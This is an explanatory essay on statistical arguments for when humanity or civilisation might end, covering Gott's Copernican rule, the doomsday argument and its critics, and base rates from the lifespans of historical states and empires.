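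Gott accepted Buch's calculation but defended the prior. He replied that once you know the age, the probabilities do add up to 1. He agreed that the rule does not apply when you know the decay rate, and said he meant it for cases where you don't. In his example, a traveller in a strange town boards tram number 100. If the trams are numbered from 1 and the traveller has no idea how big the town is, the 1/T prior gives an even chance that there are at least 200 trams. Assuming that the traveller is equally likely to board any of the trams gives the same answer.

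The other letter in *Future prospects discussed*, Goodman (1994), cited John Maynard Keynes, who had criticised the principle of indifference. This principle treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to prefer any of them. The philosopher Brian Weatherson developed a related objection in a comment on Crooked Timber's *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans* (2007). He argued that giving something a probability of 50 per cent means having reasons to think it as likely as not, which a person who knows nothing lacks. The two ages for Germany illustrate the difficulty, since ignorance about the same future event led to two different probabilities.

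Buch and Gott both multiplied the 1/T prior for a total lifespan T by another 1/T, the chance of observing something at one particular age. Caves also found that this calculation omits a factor of T, because a random moment is more likely to fall within a long lifespan than a short one. Including that factor cancels the second 1/T, so the age only rules out shorter lifespans. Gott's predictions therefore need a prior of 1/T² instead.

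In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, Monton and Kierland reply that the prior can describe things that exist now, and that such a prior already gives long-lived things their extra weight. This answers the mathematical point. Caves himself shows that Gott's predictions follow if the lifespans of things in progress have a 1/T distribution. The remaining disagreement is about when there is good reason to assume that distribution.

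### Would you bet on an old dog?

Caves challenged Gott to bet on the rule. In December 1999 he had a notarised list of 24 dogs belonging to members of his department, six of them more than ten years old. Under Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of reaching twice its current age. For each of the six older dogs, Caves offered to pay Gott $2,000 if it reached that age, and Gott would pay him $1,000 if it didn't. If the rule was right, Gott could expect to gain $3,000 and had only an 11 per cent chance of losing money. Gott declined, saying, "I don't do bets." By June 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won $6,000.

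Gott responded that the rule applies to a random dog, or to all 24 together, and that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition. He expected his 95 per cent range to hold for at least 22 of them. Caves replied that this response gives up the interesting part of the claim, because Gott's published predictions concern single things of known age, such as the Berlin Wall.

However, everybody knows roughly how long dogs live, whereas in 1969 nobody knew whether eight years was old for the Berlin Wall. The wager shows that the rule fails badly when you know the usual lifespan, but it doesn't settle what to predict when you don't.

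Monton and Kierland defend using the rule in that second situation. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds two, one that has been erupting for minutes and another for years. It seems reasonable to expect the longer-running eruption to continue for longer. The philosopher Elliott Sober had argued that someone without data should get some instead of applying Gott's rule. Monton and Kierland answer that a person may need a prediction before the data arrive, and that it would be astonishing to see an eruption stop after millions of years just as you walked up.

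They defend a weaker claim than Gott's, that greater age often makes a longer future more likely. There is often an ordinary reason for this. For example, whatever kept the Egyptian pyramids standing for thousands of years probably still does. They accept that some things, such as adult humans, have less time left as they age. The best argument they know for the 1/T prior comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who proved that only this prior gives the same numerical predictions whatever the unit of time. But they concede that his argument rarely applies in practice, because people nearly always know something about the relevant timescale.

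Gott agrees that better information should replace the rule. When his paper appeared, Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, and the rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. Using the record of earlier presidents narrowed the range to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding election dates, the two-term limit and the risks of death or removal narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796 days, and Clinton left office after 2,795 more days. But Gott has not always kept to this restriction. He told readers of *New Scientist* that they could use the rule on their relationships and employers.

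### Do we observe at a random moment?

Gott excluded some cases from the start. You can't use his rule at a friend's wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because you are there to see it begin. Monton and Kierland explain why with a bus tour. Suppose you know that all geysers erupt either for an hour or for many years, but not which. A bus takes you to see one start and leaves after a few minutes. You would have seen the same thing in either case, so you learn nothing about how long geysers last. If the bus instead happens to pass a geyser that started a few minutes ago, that is evidence for the shorter duration, because a random moment would rarely fall so early in an eruption lasting years.

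People often ask how long something will last because it is new or in trouble, and the rule is unreliable in both cases. The present is also an unusual time for the species. The nuclear age covers only 81 of humanity's 200,000 years so far, so a moment chosen at random from that history would have a 0.04 per cent chance of falling in the nuclear age.

Gott answers that most people live in centuries with large populations, and since people make discoveries, you should expect to live at a time of many discoveries. That explains why an ordinary person might live in an extraordinary century, but it treats you as a random person instead of treating the present as a random moment. If people are what matters, the natural measure of the past is births, not years, which leads to a different argument.

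### When the rule is sound

The rule works for a large group, whatever the typical lifespan, if its members started at a steady rate and were sampled regardless of age. About 95 per cent of them will then end within their predicted ranges. This does not justify a prediction for any one member whose age you know.

Applying the rule to a single thing requires much more ignorance. You must have come across it at a moment unrelated to its stage of life, and know of no usual lifespan, deadline or cause of decay that would make some remaining times more likely than the rule implies. The starting date has to belong to the same thing whose end you are predicting, and there should be no other equally good starting date. A signal from space, newly discovered by chance and known to be ten years old, might qualify.

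Gott thinks the rule applies to humans because there are no statistics on other intelligent species. But there are statistics on mammals, and Caves argues that human survival depends mainly on what people do. The rule gives a 1-in-2,000 chance of extinction within a century. It would have given almost the same chance in 1900, before nuclear weapons existed, so the figure is reasonable only for someone who doesn't know about them.

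## Can the number of people born date the end?

The doomsday argument starts from your birth rank, which is your place in the order of all human births. If humans spread through the galaxy, everyone alive today will have been among the very first people. If humans die out soon, our birth ranks are fairly ordinary. The conclusion is that an early end is more likely than it would otherwise seem. According to *The Doomsday Argument*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), the physicist Brandon Carter had the idea first but did not publish it. Another philosopher, John Leslie, published the first clear account in 1989.

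Counting births instead of years makes the estimated risk of extinction much higher. Gott's rule gives a species that is 200,000 years old a 0.05 per cent chance of ending within a century. The same rule gives about 11.5 per cent when applied to the roughly 100 billion people born so far, assuming another 130 million are born each year. The answers differ because the population was tiny for most of those 200,000 years, and about one in twelve of all the people ever born is alive today.

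### Birth rank and Bayes's rule

Leslie's version uses Bayes's rule, a formula for revising a probability after a new observation. An observation supports whichever hypothesis made it more likely. *The End of the World*, a review in the London Review of Books of Leslie's book on the argument, uses umbrellas as an example. Raised umbrellas are evidence of rain because people are more likely to put them up in the rain than under a clear sky.

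Bostrom illustrates the argument with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. You choose an urn by tossing a coin and draw ball number 7. The chance of drawing that ball was one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so you can be 99.999 per cent sure that you chose the small urn.

Now suppose that the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion (S) or 200 trillion (L). From ordinary evidence about wars, diseases and asteroids, you give S a prior probability of 5 per cent. You then take into account that your birth rank, n, is about 100 billion. If you could equally well have had any rank, the chance of this one is 1 in 200 billion under S and 1 in 200 trillion under L, so it is 1,000 times as likely under S. Bayes's rule gives

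P(S | n) = (0.05 × 1,000)/(0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95) ≈ 98%

The exact rank makes no difference as long as it is below 200 billion, and Bostrom gets the same 98 per cent using a rank of 60 billion. But the result depends heavily on the larger total, and if that were 2 trillion instead of 200 trillion, the 5 per cent would rise only to 34 per cent.

The result also depends on the prior:

| Chance of 200 billion before using birth rank | Chance afterwards |
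|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 98% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 1% |

The argument therefore increases whatever probability you start with, and gives no answer to someone who has none. Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver objected that if you numbered the minutes since you first heard of the argument, you would have to expect to die before you finished reading their article. Bostrom's reply, *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking*, points out that the chance of dying in the next half-hour is so small to begin with that even a large increase leaves it small.

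He also reports that Leslie put the prior risk of extinction within 200 years at about 5 per cent, yet still thought humans had a 70 per cent chance of colonising the galaxy. Leslie would not have been so hopeful if he had applied a thousandfold shift to that prior. This may be partly because he thought the argument much weaker if the future is not yet determined, since there would then be no fixed total of humans for your birth rank to be evidence about.

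### What the argument assumes

Critics mostly accept the arithmetic but question whether you can treat your birth rank like the number on a ball drawn at random. Doing so relies on what Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption, that you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class of observers. Bostrom explains in *Beyond the Doomsday Argument* that the sampling is only a metaphor, so nothing has to have actually selected you.

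The calculation also requires an observer reference class that includes every human who will ever live, whichever hypothesis is true, and excludes other species whose lifespans you already know about. You must know your birth rank, at least roughly, and your prior must not already reflect it. Your existence must not itself be evidence for the larger total.

Leslie defended self-sampling with a thought experiment. An experimenter raises three people of one sex in one century and 5,000 of the other sex in another. You are one of these people and know that you are female, but you don't know whether your group is the large one. You should bet that it is, because if everyone bets this way, 5,000 people win and three lose. This is a good reason to think people can treat themselves as random members of a group spread over centuries. But both groups certainly exist in Leslie's example, whereas the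 doomsday argument compares a future full of people with one in which those people never live.

Bostrom looked for a better justification. With the urn, you can ask what you would have expected just before you read the number on the ball. To do the same with birth rank, you would have to imagine having all the present evidence about threats to humanity but no idea how many people had lived before you. Bostrom could not find a situation that met these conditions, and he concluded that people who don't already find the assumption convincing can reject it.

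### From births to years

The argument is about a number of births, so turning it into a date requires a forecast of the birth rate. The best-known conversion is in *The doomsday calculation* by the science writer William Poundstone (2019), which gives 760 years as the "standard answer" to how long humans have left. This figure is a median. If 100 billion people have been born so far, Gott's rule gives an even chance that no more than another 100 billion will be. At 130 million births a year, those births would take about 770 years.

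Estimates of past births vary. Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* uses 117 billion past births and 132 million new ones a year, which gives a median of about 890 years left, with a 50 per cent range from 295 to 2,659 years. Bostrom's figure of 60 billion past births gives a median of about 460 years at the same birth rate.

The future birth rate can change the date by much more:

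| Births from now on | Years until another 100 billion births |
|---|---|
| Grow by 1 per cent a year | 220 |
| Stay at 130 million a year | 770 |
| Fall by 0.1 per cent a year | 1,470 |
| Halve at once, then stay constant | 1,540 |
| Drop to 1 million a year, then stay constant | 100,000 |
| Fall by 1 per cent a year | never |

In the last row, only 13 billion more people would ever be born, and births would drop below one a year after about 1,900 years. The total would be as small as the argument predicts, without any catastrophe. In the row above, the small total is compatible with a very long future. For this reason, Bostrom (1998) insisted in *Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?*, an email to a discussion list, that the argument gives no dates until you specify the future population.

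News reports can make the method look more precise, or more reassuring, than it is. Scientific American's *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years* uses the same 117 billion births but calculates an upper limit instead of a median. It gives a 95 per cent probability that no more than 2.34 trillion people will ever be born, a total that would take 17,100 years to reach at 130 million births a year. The method therefore makes extinction 95 per cent likely within the period in the headline. The same figures give an even chance of extinction within 900 years.

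Poundstone's estimate of 760 years also depends on a prior, because Gott's rule assumes that the probability of a total of N births is proportional to 1/N. If you instead started by thinking that every total from 100 billion to 200 trillion was equally likely, taking your birth rank into account would reduce your median estimate of the time left from about 770,000 years to 34,000 years. The chance of an end within the next 100 billion births would then be only 9 per cent.

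Using his prior, Gott also estimated the chance that humans will colonise the galaxy at about one in a billion, because he expected colonisation to produce at least a billion times as many people as have lived so far. This estimate is far too confident given that it uses no evidence about rockets, planets or human behaviour.

Poundstone first thought the argument was "completely nuts" but came to accept Gott's version as valid, given its assumptions. He adds that people who think seriously about nuclear war, bioterrorism, climate change and AI may consider a 50% chance of lasting another 760 years rather good. But evidence about those risks is a reason to replace Gott's rule, as Gott accepts.

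### Who counts as an observer?

The number of past births depends on the observer reference class, the group of which you consider yourself a random member. At 130 million births a year, every 13 billion people added to the past moves the median predicted end a century later. Counting Neanderthals and other early hominins therefore postpones the predicted end, and a narrower class brings it closer. For example, about 5.2 billion people have been born in the last 40 years. If your class is everyone born since the start of that period, including people not yet born, Gott's rule gives an even chance that births will end within another 40 years, although the choice of class doesn't change the risks to humanity.

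Leslie did not think this was a problem. In his view, you can choose the class to suit the question. When you count the red balls in an urn, you can decide where red ends and orange begins. Similarly, you may count descendants with three arms or "godlike intelligence" as human, or leave them out and ask only about people like us.

This works when the choice of class changes the question, but not when two classes will end together. Bostrom asks you to suppose that humans will die out at the same time as the people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA, and that you give this a 25 per cent chance of happening before 2100. The second group has existed for much less time, so using it produces a different final probability for the same event. Leslie replied that a suitable prior would prevent absurd results from narrow classes, but here the prior is 25 per cent for both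 classes, so it can't remove the contradiction. Gott's rule had the same difficulty with the Berlin Wall and the division of Germany.

Another problem is deciding which minds to count. Olum (2000), a physicist, imagines in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* that God tosses a coin and creates ten humans if it lands heads, or ten humans and 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. You find that you are human. If chimpanzees belong to the reference class, self-sampling makes heads 99 per cent likely. If they are not clever enough to belong, the chance stays at 50 per cent. Olum finds it strange that the answer should depend on how intelligent chimpanzees are when you already know that you aren't one.

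The reference class also determines what "the end" means. If it includes only *Homo sapiens*, it could end because our descendants change too much to belong to it. Bostrom therefore counts an early transition to "posthumans", as well as a falling population, among the outcomes that would satisfy the argument. If the class includes these descendants, the total stays small only if they all die out or become few. Leslie thought the choice hardly mattered for the next few centuries because people were unlikely to transfer human thought to machines in that time. Bostrom objected that many researchers expected machines with human-level thought before 2050. If such machines count, the next 100 billion "births" could happen much sooner than a forecast of human births suggests.

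Bostrom thinks the class can't include everything that exists, since you couldn't have been a rock, but must include people born before you. He concludes that the choice between these limits is partly subjective. That weakens the argument considerably, because a person can avoid its conclusion by choosing a different class without making a logical error.

### Would early humans have been misled?

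A prehistoric human who used the argument would have predicted far too few descendants. The millionth person would have concluded with 90 per cent confidence that no more than 10 million people would ever live. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom answers that a method based on probability is bound to mislead some people. If everybody who ever lives guesses that they are not in the first tenth of humanity, 90 per cent of them will be right.

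This answers the claim that one early failure refutes the argument, but it doesn't show that the guess is reliable for somebody with your birth rank. Suppose there are 100 species, of which five small ones end after 200 billion births and 95 large ones end after 200 trillion. Each has one member whose birth rank is 100 billion. If these 100 individuals start with the correct prior of 5 per cent that their species is small and then use the doomsday argument, each will be 98 per cent sure that it is small, but only five will be right.

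Bostrom agrees that the argument fails in such a case, because the calculation leaves out other observers who belong in the class. This breaks what he calls the "no-outsider requirement". If you know what proportion of species are short-lived, your birth rank should not change your estimate. But he says that merely suspecting there are aliens does not cancel the argument. If you don't know the proportion, your low rank is evidence that short-lived species are more common than you thought.

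### The self-indication assumption

The disagreement is then about whether one species with an uncertain future should be treated like many species with different known futures. Olum thinks it should. He treats people who might have existed the same as people who do exist, which leads to the self-indication assumption, under which your existence is evidence that there are many observers. If one hypothesis implies twice as many people as another, you double its relative weight before considering your birth rank.

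This exactly cancels the doomsday argument. The table applies it to the earlier case:

| Stage | 200 billion people | 200 trillion people |
|---|---|---|
| Prior from ordinary evidence | 5% | 95% |
| After taking your existence into account | 0.005% | 99.995% |
| After taking your birth rank into account | 5% | 95% |

The odds of the larger total rise by a factor of 1,000 because it gives you more chances to exist, then fall by the same factor because a particular birth rank is less likely in a larger population. Bostrom traces the idea to the philosopher Dennis Dieks in 1992. Tomas Kopf, Pavel Krtous and Don Page showed in 1994 that the two effects cancel exactly, and Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock seem to have discovered the objection independently in 1999.

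Olum explains the dispute with another coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. In Leslie and Bostrom's analysis, you start with even odds, and learning your room number raises the probability of heads to 99 per cent. In Olum's, you start with a 99 per cent probability of tails, because most of the people who might exist are in that outcome, and learning your room number brings the odds back to even.

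To decide between these answers, Olum imagines an experimenter who recruits the occupants from a large pool. If she chooses people at random, being chosen is evidence for tails, and his answer is correct. If she guaranteed you a place however the coin landed, being chosen is not evidence either way, and the other answer is correct. But she could not have guaranteed places to all 1,000 people, because only ten would get one after heads. Olum argues that the doomsday argument assumes that you were certain to exist but that most people in a larger future were not. This is the best argument for self-indication, because it explains the doomsday argument's mistake as well as avoiding its conclusion.

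Self-sampling without self-indication has another odd consequence. The number on a ball is evidence about an urn without affecting what is in it, so the common objection that your birth rank can't cause an asteroid impact is weak. But Olum describes a harder case, based on one of Bostrom's. Astronomers expect with 90 per cent probability that a nearby star will explode and cause severe damage on Earth. Humans firmly commit to colonising space if it does, which would greatly increase the number of people who ever live, and to staying at home otherwise. By the doomsday reasoning, your low birth rank makes the explosion unlikely, and this would be so even if the star had already exploded and its light had not yet reached us. Bostrom thought that such results were less bad than they seem, but Olum considers them reason enough to reject the reasoning.

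### The presumptuous philosopher

Self-indication also has a strange consequence, which Bostrom illustrates with a story set in 2100. Physicists have narrowed the possible theories of everything to two equally plausible ones. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. Before the physicists run a simple experiment to decide between them, a "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely. Self-indication implies that the philosopher is right. It also implies that if you give an infinite universe any chance at all, you should be certain that the universe is infinite, even though that is a question for astronomers.

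Your birth rank can't cancel the preference for universes with many observers here, because you know your rank among humans but not among all observers in the universe. Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, argues that the doomsday argument works even for people who have no idea of their birth rank, and uses this to defend self-indication against Bostrom.

Olum partly accepts the story's conclusion. He thinks the philosopher would be right if the two theories were equally credible before anyone considered the number of observers. He also suggests that a theory might deserve a lower prior in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes, which would make the two theories equally credible again. But if the same penalty applied to large human populations, it would cancel the effect of self-indication and bring back the doomsday argument. Olum therefore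 needs a reason to apply it to universes but not to the human future. One possible reason is that evidence about wars and asteroids bears on how long humans will last, while we have no comparable evidence about the size of the universe beyond what we can see.

In *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković (2003) argue that Olum's defence of self-indication fails, but that a person can consistently reject both self-indication and the doomsday argument. Bostrom does this by letting the observer reference class vary, even for the same person at different times. As a result, he can no longer say which class is correct, so reasonable people with the same evidence could disagree about the chance of extinction.

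Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, tries to make the argument work whether or not self-indication is true. He averages over the ways that observers might be distributed through space. A universe can then contain many observers without any one civilisation being large, so a preference for crowded universes doesn't change how many people he expects in ours. He estimates the risk of global catastrophe at 0.2 per cent a year for the coming century, or about 18 per cent in total. Even if this avoids Olum's objection, the estimate depends on a prior for the sizes of civilisations, and we know of only one civilisation.

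Dieks later questioned the prior itself, arguing in *Reasoning about the future* (2007) that our ordinary estimates already reflect our place in history. For example, anyone who estimates the risk of nuclear war this century takes into account that the bomb has been invented and that no such war has happened yet. If Dieks is right, adjusting the estimate again for our early birth rank counts that knowledge twice. His objection doesn't require a preference for crowded universes, so it avoids the presumptuous philosopher problem. Leslie's supporters could reply that knowing the date is different from considering how unusual our birth rank would be if humanity had a long future. But how unusual our rank would be is evidence only if self-sampling applies, which Bostrom could not prove.

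## What do the lifespans of past states imply?

Unlike Gott's rule and the doomsday argument, a base rate for collapse requires a record of similar cases. The forecaster lists past states or empires, gives each a start and end date, and fits a distribution to their lifespans to estimate a hazard rate. Studies of this kind put the average lifespan at roughly two or three centuries, but they disagree about whether old states were more likely to fall than young ones.

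### Do states become more fragile with age?

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found no effect of age on an empire's risk of collapse. He used dates that Rein Taagepera had compiled in the 1970s for 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. Their lifespans fitted an exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years, which implies a constant risk of about 1 in 220 a year.

In *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, Ciliberti (2025) repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. Their mean lifespan was 298 years and the median was 210, close to the 207 expected from an exponential distribution with that mean. The lifespans did not differ significantly from that distribution (p = 0.71). Ciliberti notes that this doesn't prove the distribution is exponential. The test is also too lenient, because he took the curve's mean from the same data. He argues that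 the risk is constant because empires compete with neighbours who are adapting too, so long experience brings no lasting advantage.

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found instead that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. They applied survival analysis, a method from medical research, to 324 states that existed between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE, taken from a list called MOROS (Mortality of States). They checked the result against 291 political units in Seshat, a database of historical societies. The human risk of death, by comparison, keeps doubling every six or seven years, according to the University of Exeter. Hardly anyone therefore lives much past 100, whereas a few states lasted for millennia.

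In the study, 200 years is the age at which the risk stops rising. News coverage sometimes reported it as an average lifespan, as in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023).

Sample size may explain part of the disagreement, since 41 lifespans are enough to detect strong ageing but not a moderate effect. It doesn't explain Ciliberti's result as easily. Strong ageing would bunch lifespans together, making their standard deviation much smaller than the mean, but in his data it is 310 years, slightly above the mean.

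The choice of cases probably matters more. Three of Ciliberti's four shortest-lived empires, including the Third Reich, date from after 1800, where Scheffer's list ends. His longest-lived include Elam, in what is now Iran, at around 2,000 years, and Venice, at just over 1,000. Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse who compiled MOROS and worked on the ageing study, left both out. He excluded 30 cases because their dates were too uncertain or they might not have been states (Kemp 2024, *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*). He also required institutions that could work without a charismatic ruler, which tends to remove realms that died with their founder. Leaving out very short-lived states makes young states look safer, and leaving out very long-lived ones makes old states look more fragile, so both choices strengthen the appearance of ageing.

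Scheffer's team suggest several possible causes of ageing, including environmental damage, growing inequality and rising complexity. They also point to slower recovery from shocks, which often precedes a sudden change in a complex system. Kemp's BBC article *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) gives the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest as an example. They went through crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and their populations recovered more slowly from droughts shortly before each collapse. According to the magazine Resource, such examples are not irrefutable evidence, and Scheffer told the magazine that most premodern states have left no suitable data.

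A more recent model makes ageing part of its equation. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, propose that an empire's territory x changes at the rate

dx/dt = rx(1 − e^(αt))

where t is the time since the empire's peak. The term e^(αt) represents the burden of administration, which grows exponentially whatever the size of the empire. The curve fits fourteen empires closely, but every curve of this form rises and then falls, and every empire in the sample had already fallen. The fits also leave out some abrupt losses as probable quirks of reporting. One of these is the Portuguese Empire's loss of 90 per cent of its area between 1820 and 1822, although Brazil really did become independent in 1822. Ciliberti found that empires lasting less than three centuries typically stayed near their maximum size until the end, so gradual decline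 is not the general pattern.

### From lifespans to a probability

At a constant hazard of 1 in 220 a year, the chance of ending within 50 years is

1 − e^(−50/220) ≈ 20%

Ciliberti's mean of 298 years lowers this to 15 per cent. *Contact Inequality* (2020), a paper on extraterrestrial civilisations, fits an exponential distribution with a mean of 336 years to a different list of human civilisations, which gives 14 per cent. It warns that its list is neither representative nor unbiased.

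To see what ageing would change, suppose that the hazard starts at zero, rises linearly until age 200 and then stays constant. For the mean lifespan to remain 220 years, the hazard must level off at 1 in 131 a year. These figures are illustrative, not Scheffer's fitted curve.

| Present age of the state | Chance of ending within 50 years, constant hazard | Chance of ending within 50 years, rising hazard |
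|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% |
| 50 | 20% | 13% |
| 100 | 20% | 21% |
| 150 | 20% | 28% |
| 200 or more | 20% | 32% |

With the rising hazard, a new state is most likely to end at the age of about 162, which is the closest this literature comes to a predicted end date. But the chance of its ending within 50 years of that age is only 36 per cent, and once it has passed 200, no later year stands out as the most likely.

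If the risk of ending rises with age, the forecaster has to decide how old "we" are, as with Gott's rule. In this illustration, an international order that began in 1945 has an 18 per cent chance of ending within 50 years, while an industrial society that began around 1760 has a 32 per cent chance. With a constant hazard, age would not affect the forecast.

### What counts as an end?

The 20 per cent figure is the chance that a political unit ends, which need not involve a collapse. Kemp defines a state as a set of central institutions that impose rules on the people of a territory and extract resources from them. In MOROS, a state can end through the loss of government, writing and much of the population, as in Mycenaean Greece. It can also end through a palace coup that starts a new dynasty, or through a change in political form, such as Rome's from republic to empire.

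China's history shows how much a state's measured lifespan depends on what counts as one state. Kemp mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties between 221 BCE and 1912 CE. If they had followed one another without overlapping, they would have lasted less than 100 years each on average. Treating China as a single state with changing rulers gives one lifespan of more than 2,100 years for the same period. Ciliberti's data combine the two approaches, with each Chinese dynasty as a separate empire and Rome and Byzantium together as one.

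The ageing pattern remained when Scheffer's team excluded dynasties, so changes of ruling family don't explain it. We still don't know how many of the other endings were collapses. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which hosts MOROS, warns that the list doesn't yet separate collapses from changes of elite or losses of independence. It also describes a stricter version, in which a state ends only when it loses its independence for more than 25 years, but this would still count a peaceful annexation. If one ending in four were a collapse, the 20 per cent chance would become about 5 per cent, but nobody has sorted the cases to find the real proportion.

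A state's end can also be hard to date. The Byzantine Empire lost much of its territory to the Islamic caliphates in the seventh century, lost Constantinople to crusaders in 1204, and lost it for good to the Ottomans in 1453. Counting from the division of the Roman Empire in 395, it lasted about 250, 809 or 1,058 years, depending on which loss counts as its end. Scheffer's team used both the earliest and the latest credible dates, which tests whether the pattern holds with either choice but doesn't settle which date is right.

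The end of a state is also not always a disaster for its population. Kemp, who also wrote *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a book about collapse, stresses that many premodern states were predatory and that communities often survived them, sometimes in better conditions. A forecast based on his list is therefore of little help in estimating how many people would die.

### States that left no record

A state that lasted for centuries usually left more inscriptions, coins and chronicles than one that failed within a decade. Lists of known states therefore probably include too few short-lived ones. This makes the average lifespan look too long and can make states appear to age.

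Suppose that the true hazard is constant at 1/τ a year and that a state's chance of entering the list is proportional to how long it lasted. Among the listed states, the hazard at age t is then

h(t) = t/(τ(τ + t))

With τ = 110 years, the listed states last 220 years on average. Their apparent risk of ending is 0.08 per cent a year at age 10, 0.43 per cent at 100 and 0.59 per cent at 200, then rises slowly towards the true rate of 0.91 per cent. The curve rises and gradually flattens, much as Scheffer's does, even though the true risk in this example doesn't increase with age. The true chance of a state ending within 50 years would be 37 per cent, not 20 per cent.

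This example assumes a strong bias, since a state that lasted 200 years would be twenty times as likely to appear in the list as one that lasted ten. That is hard to believe for well-documented regions but easier to believe for small ancient states elsewhere. A weaker bias would account for only part of the rise.

### Does a connected world belong in the class?

Scheffer's team left out recently formed states, according to Resource, partly because many still exist and partly because modern states behave differently. Survival analysis can include existing states by recording how long they have lasted so far, so the first reason does not require excluding them. The second reason makes it doubtful that the rate at which past states ended applies today.

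A rough check suggests that a 20 per cent chance of ending within 50 years is too high for modern states. About 150 independent countries existed in 1976, so that rate would mean about 30 losses by 2026. Fewer than ten dissolved or merged into another state, including the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia, Czechoslovakia and East Germany. Revolutions and coups were much more common, so the rate would fit better if they counted as endings.

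Historians have also questioned whether the cases are similar enough to group together. Ciliberti cites Susan Reynolds, who argued in 2006 that calling the Roman, Mongol and British polities "empires" could create false analogies. Kemp answers a similar objection to the word "state" by choosing a definition broad enough to cover both ancient Egypt and the modern United States. That definition allows a long list of states, but it doesn't show that Egypt's lifespan is informative about America's.

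The lifespans of individual states are not enough to predict world collapse, because they don't show how often many states fall together. Thirty countries could end separately over 50 years without world society collapsing, while a single shock could bring down many at once. The closest precedent for states falling together is the network of Bronze Age states whose fall Kemp dates to roughly 1177 BCE, but one case is not enough to estimate a frequency.

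Greater connection between societies could raise or lower the risk of collapse. Scheffer told Resource that technology and economic cooperation may stabilise today's society, although he did not rule out that the old pattern still holds. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) argues that connections can also spread failure, as in the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and the Covid pandemic. Trade can feed a region after a failed harvest, but it can also make the region dependent on distant suppliers. Records of societies with far weaker links can't establish which effect is larger, and Kemp calls it "unclear" whether the present world-system follows the pattern he found.

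### The natural risk of human extinction

There are no past extinctions of *Homo sapiens* to count, but the species' survival so far limits how high the risk from some causes is likely to be. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) covers only natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes. If the risk from these causes has been constant, a high rate would have made the species' long survival very unlikely.

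Over 200,000 years, an extinction risk of about 1 in 14,000 a year would have left humanity only a one-in-a-million chance of surviving until now, so the researchers rule out higher rates with near certainty. A risk of 1 in 87,000 a year would have left a one-in-ten chance, so they have only modest confidence that the true rate is below this. Using the two million years that the genus *Homo* has existed lowers the second bound to 1 in 870,000. These are upper limits, and the true rate could be much lower.

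One objection is that only a species that has survived can do this calculation. If science takes a long time to develop, anyone who asks the question will find a long past, however dangerous the world is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection with several models. If the ability to study the past arises by chance at a constant rate, the strictest bound weakens by a factor of only about 1.2, however low that rate is. This is because the few species that developed the ability in a very dangerous world would have done so early, and would find a short past.

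The bound fails if science almost always needs nearly 200,000 years to appear. The researchers consider this implausible because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe. The bound also agrees with evidence from other species, which could die out without removing the people who study them. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per year for each species.

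The argument covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. Nearly all of the 200,000 years passed without nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, so surviving those years is no evidence that people can survive these newer threats. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound for all natural causes combined. Kennedy's odds and the one-in-a-thousand figure are both guesses, and the 81 years since the first nuclear explosion are too few to test them well. The method that gives 1 in 87,000 for natural causes rules out only risks above about 1 in 35 a year when applied to that period.

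## How have dated forecasts of collapse fared?

The lifespans of past states give a hazard rate but no particular year. Some forecasters have instead dated a collapse by extending a trend or modelling society, and some of their dates have passed. Paul Ehrlich expected mass famine in the 1970s, and Peter Turchin expected unrest to peak around 2020. The best-known model, World3, puts the turning point at about the present. One forecast of extinction from falling birth rates runs to 2394, so people alive today can check only its early stages.

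### Famine in the 1970s

Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes governments started. He extrapolated population growth in poor countries and judged that farmers could not keep up. Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) calls the book arguably the most influential text behind fears of overpopulation.

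He was right about population growth, since the world gained nearly 900 million people between 1968 and 1980. But the world's food supply per person rose, and famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed millions of people in the 1970s, not the hundreds of millions he had forecast.

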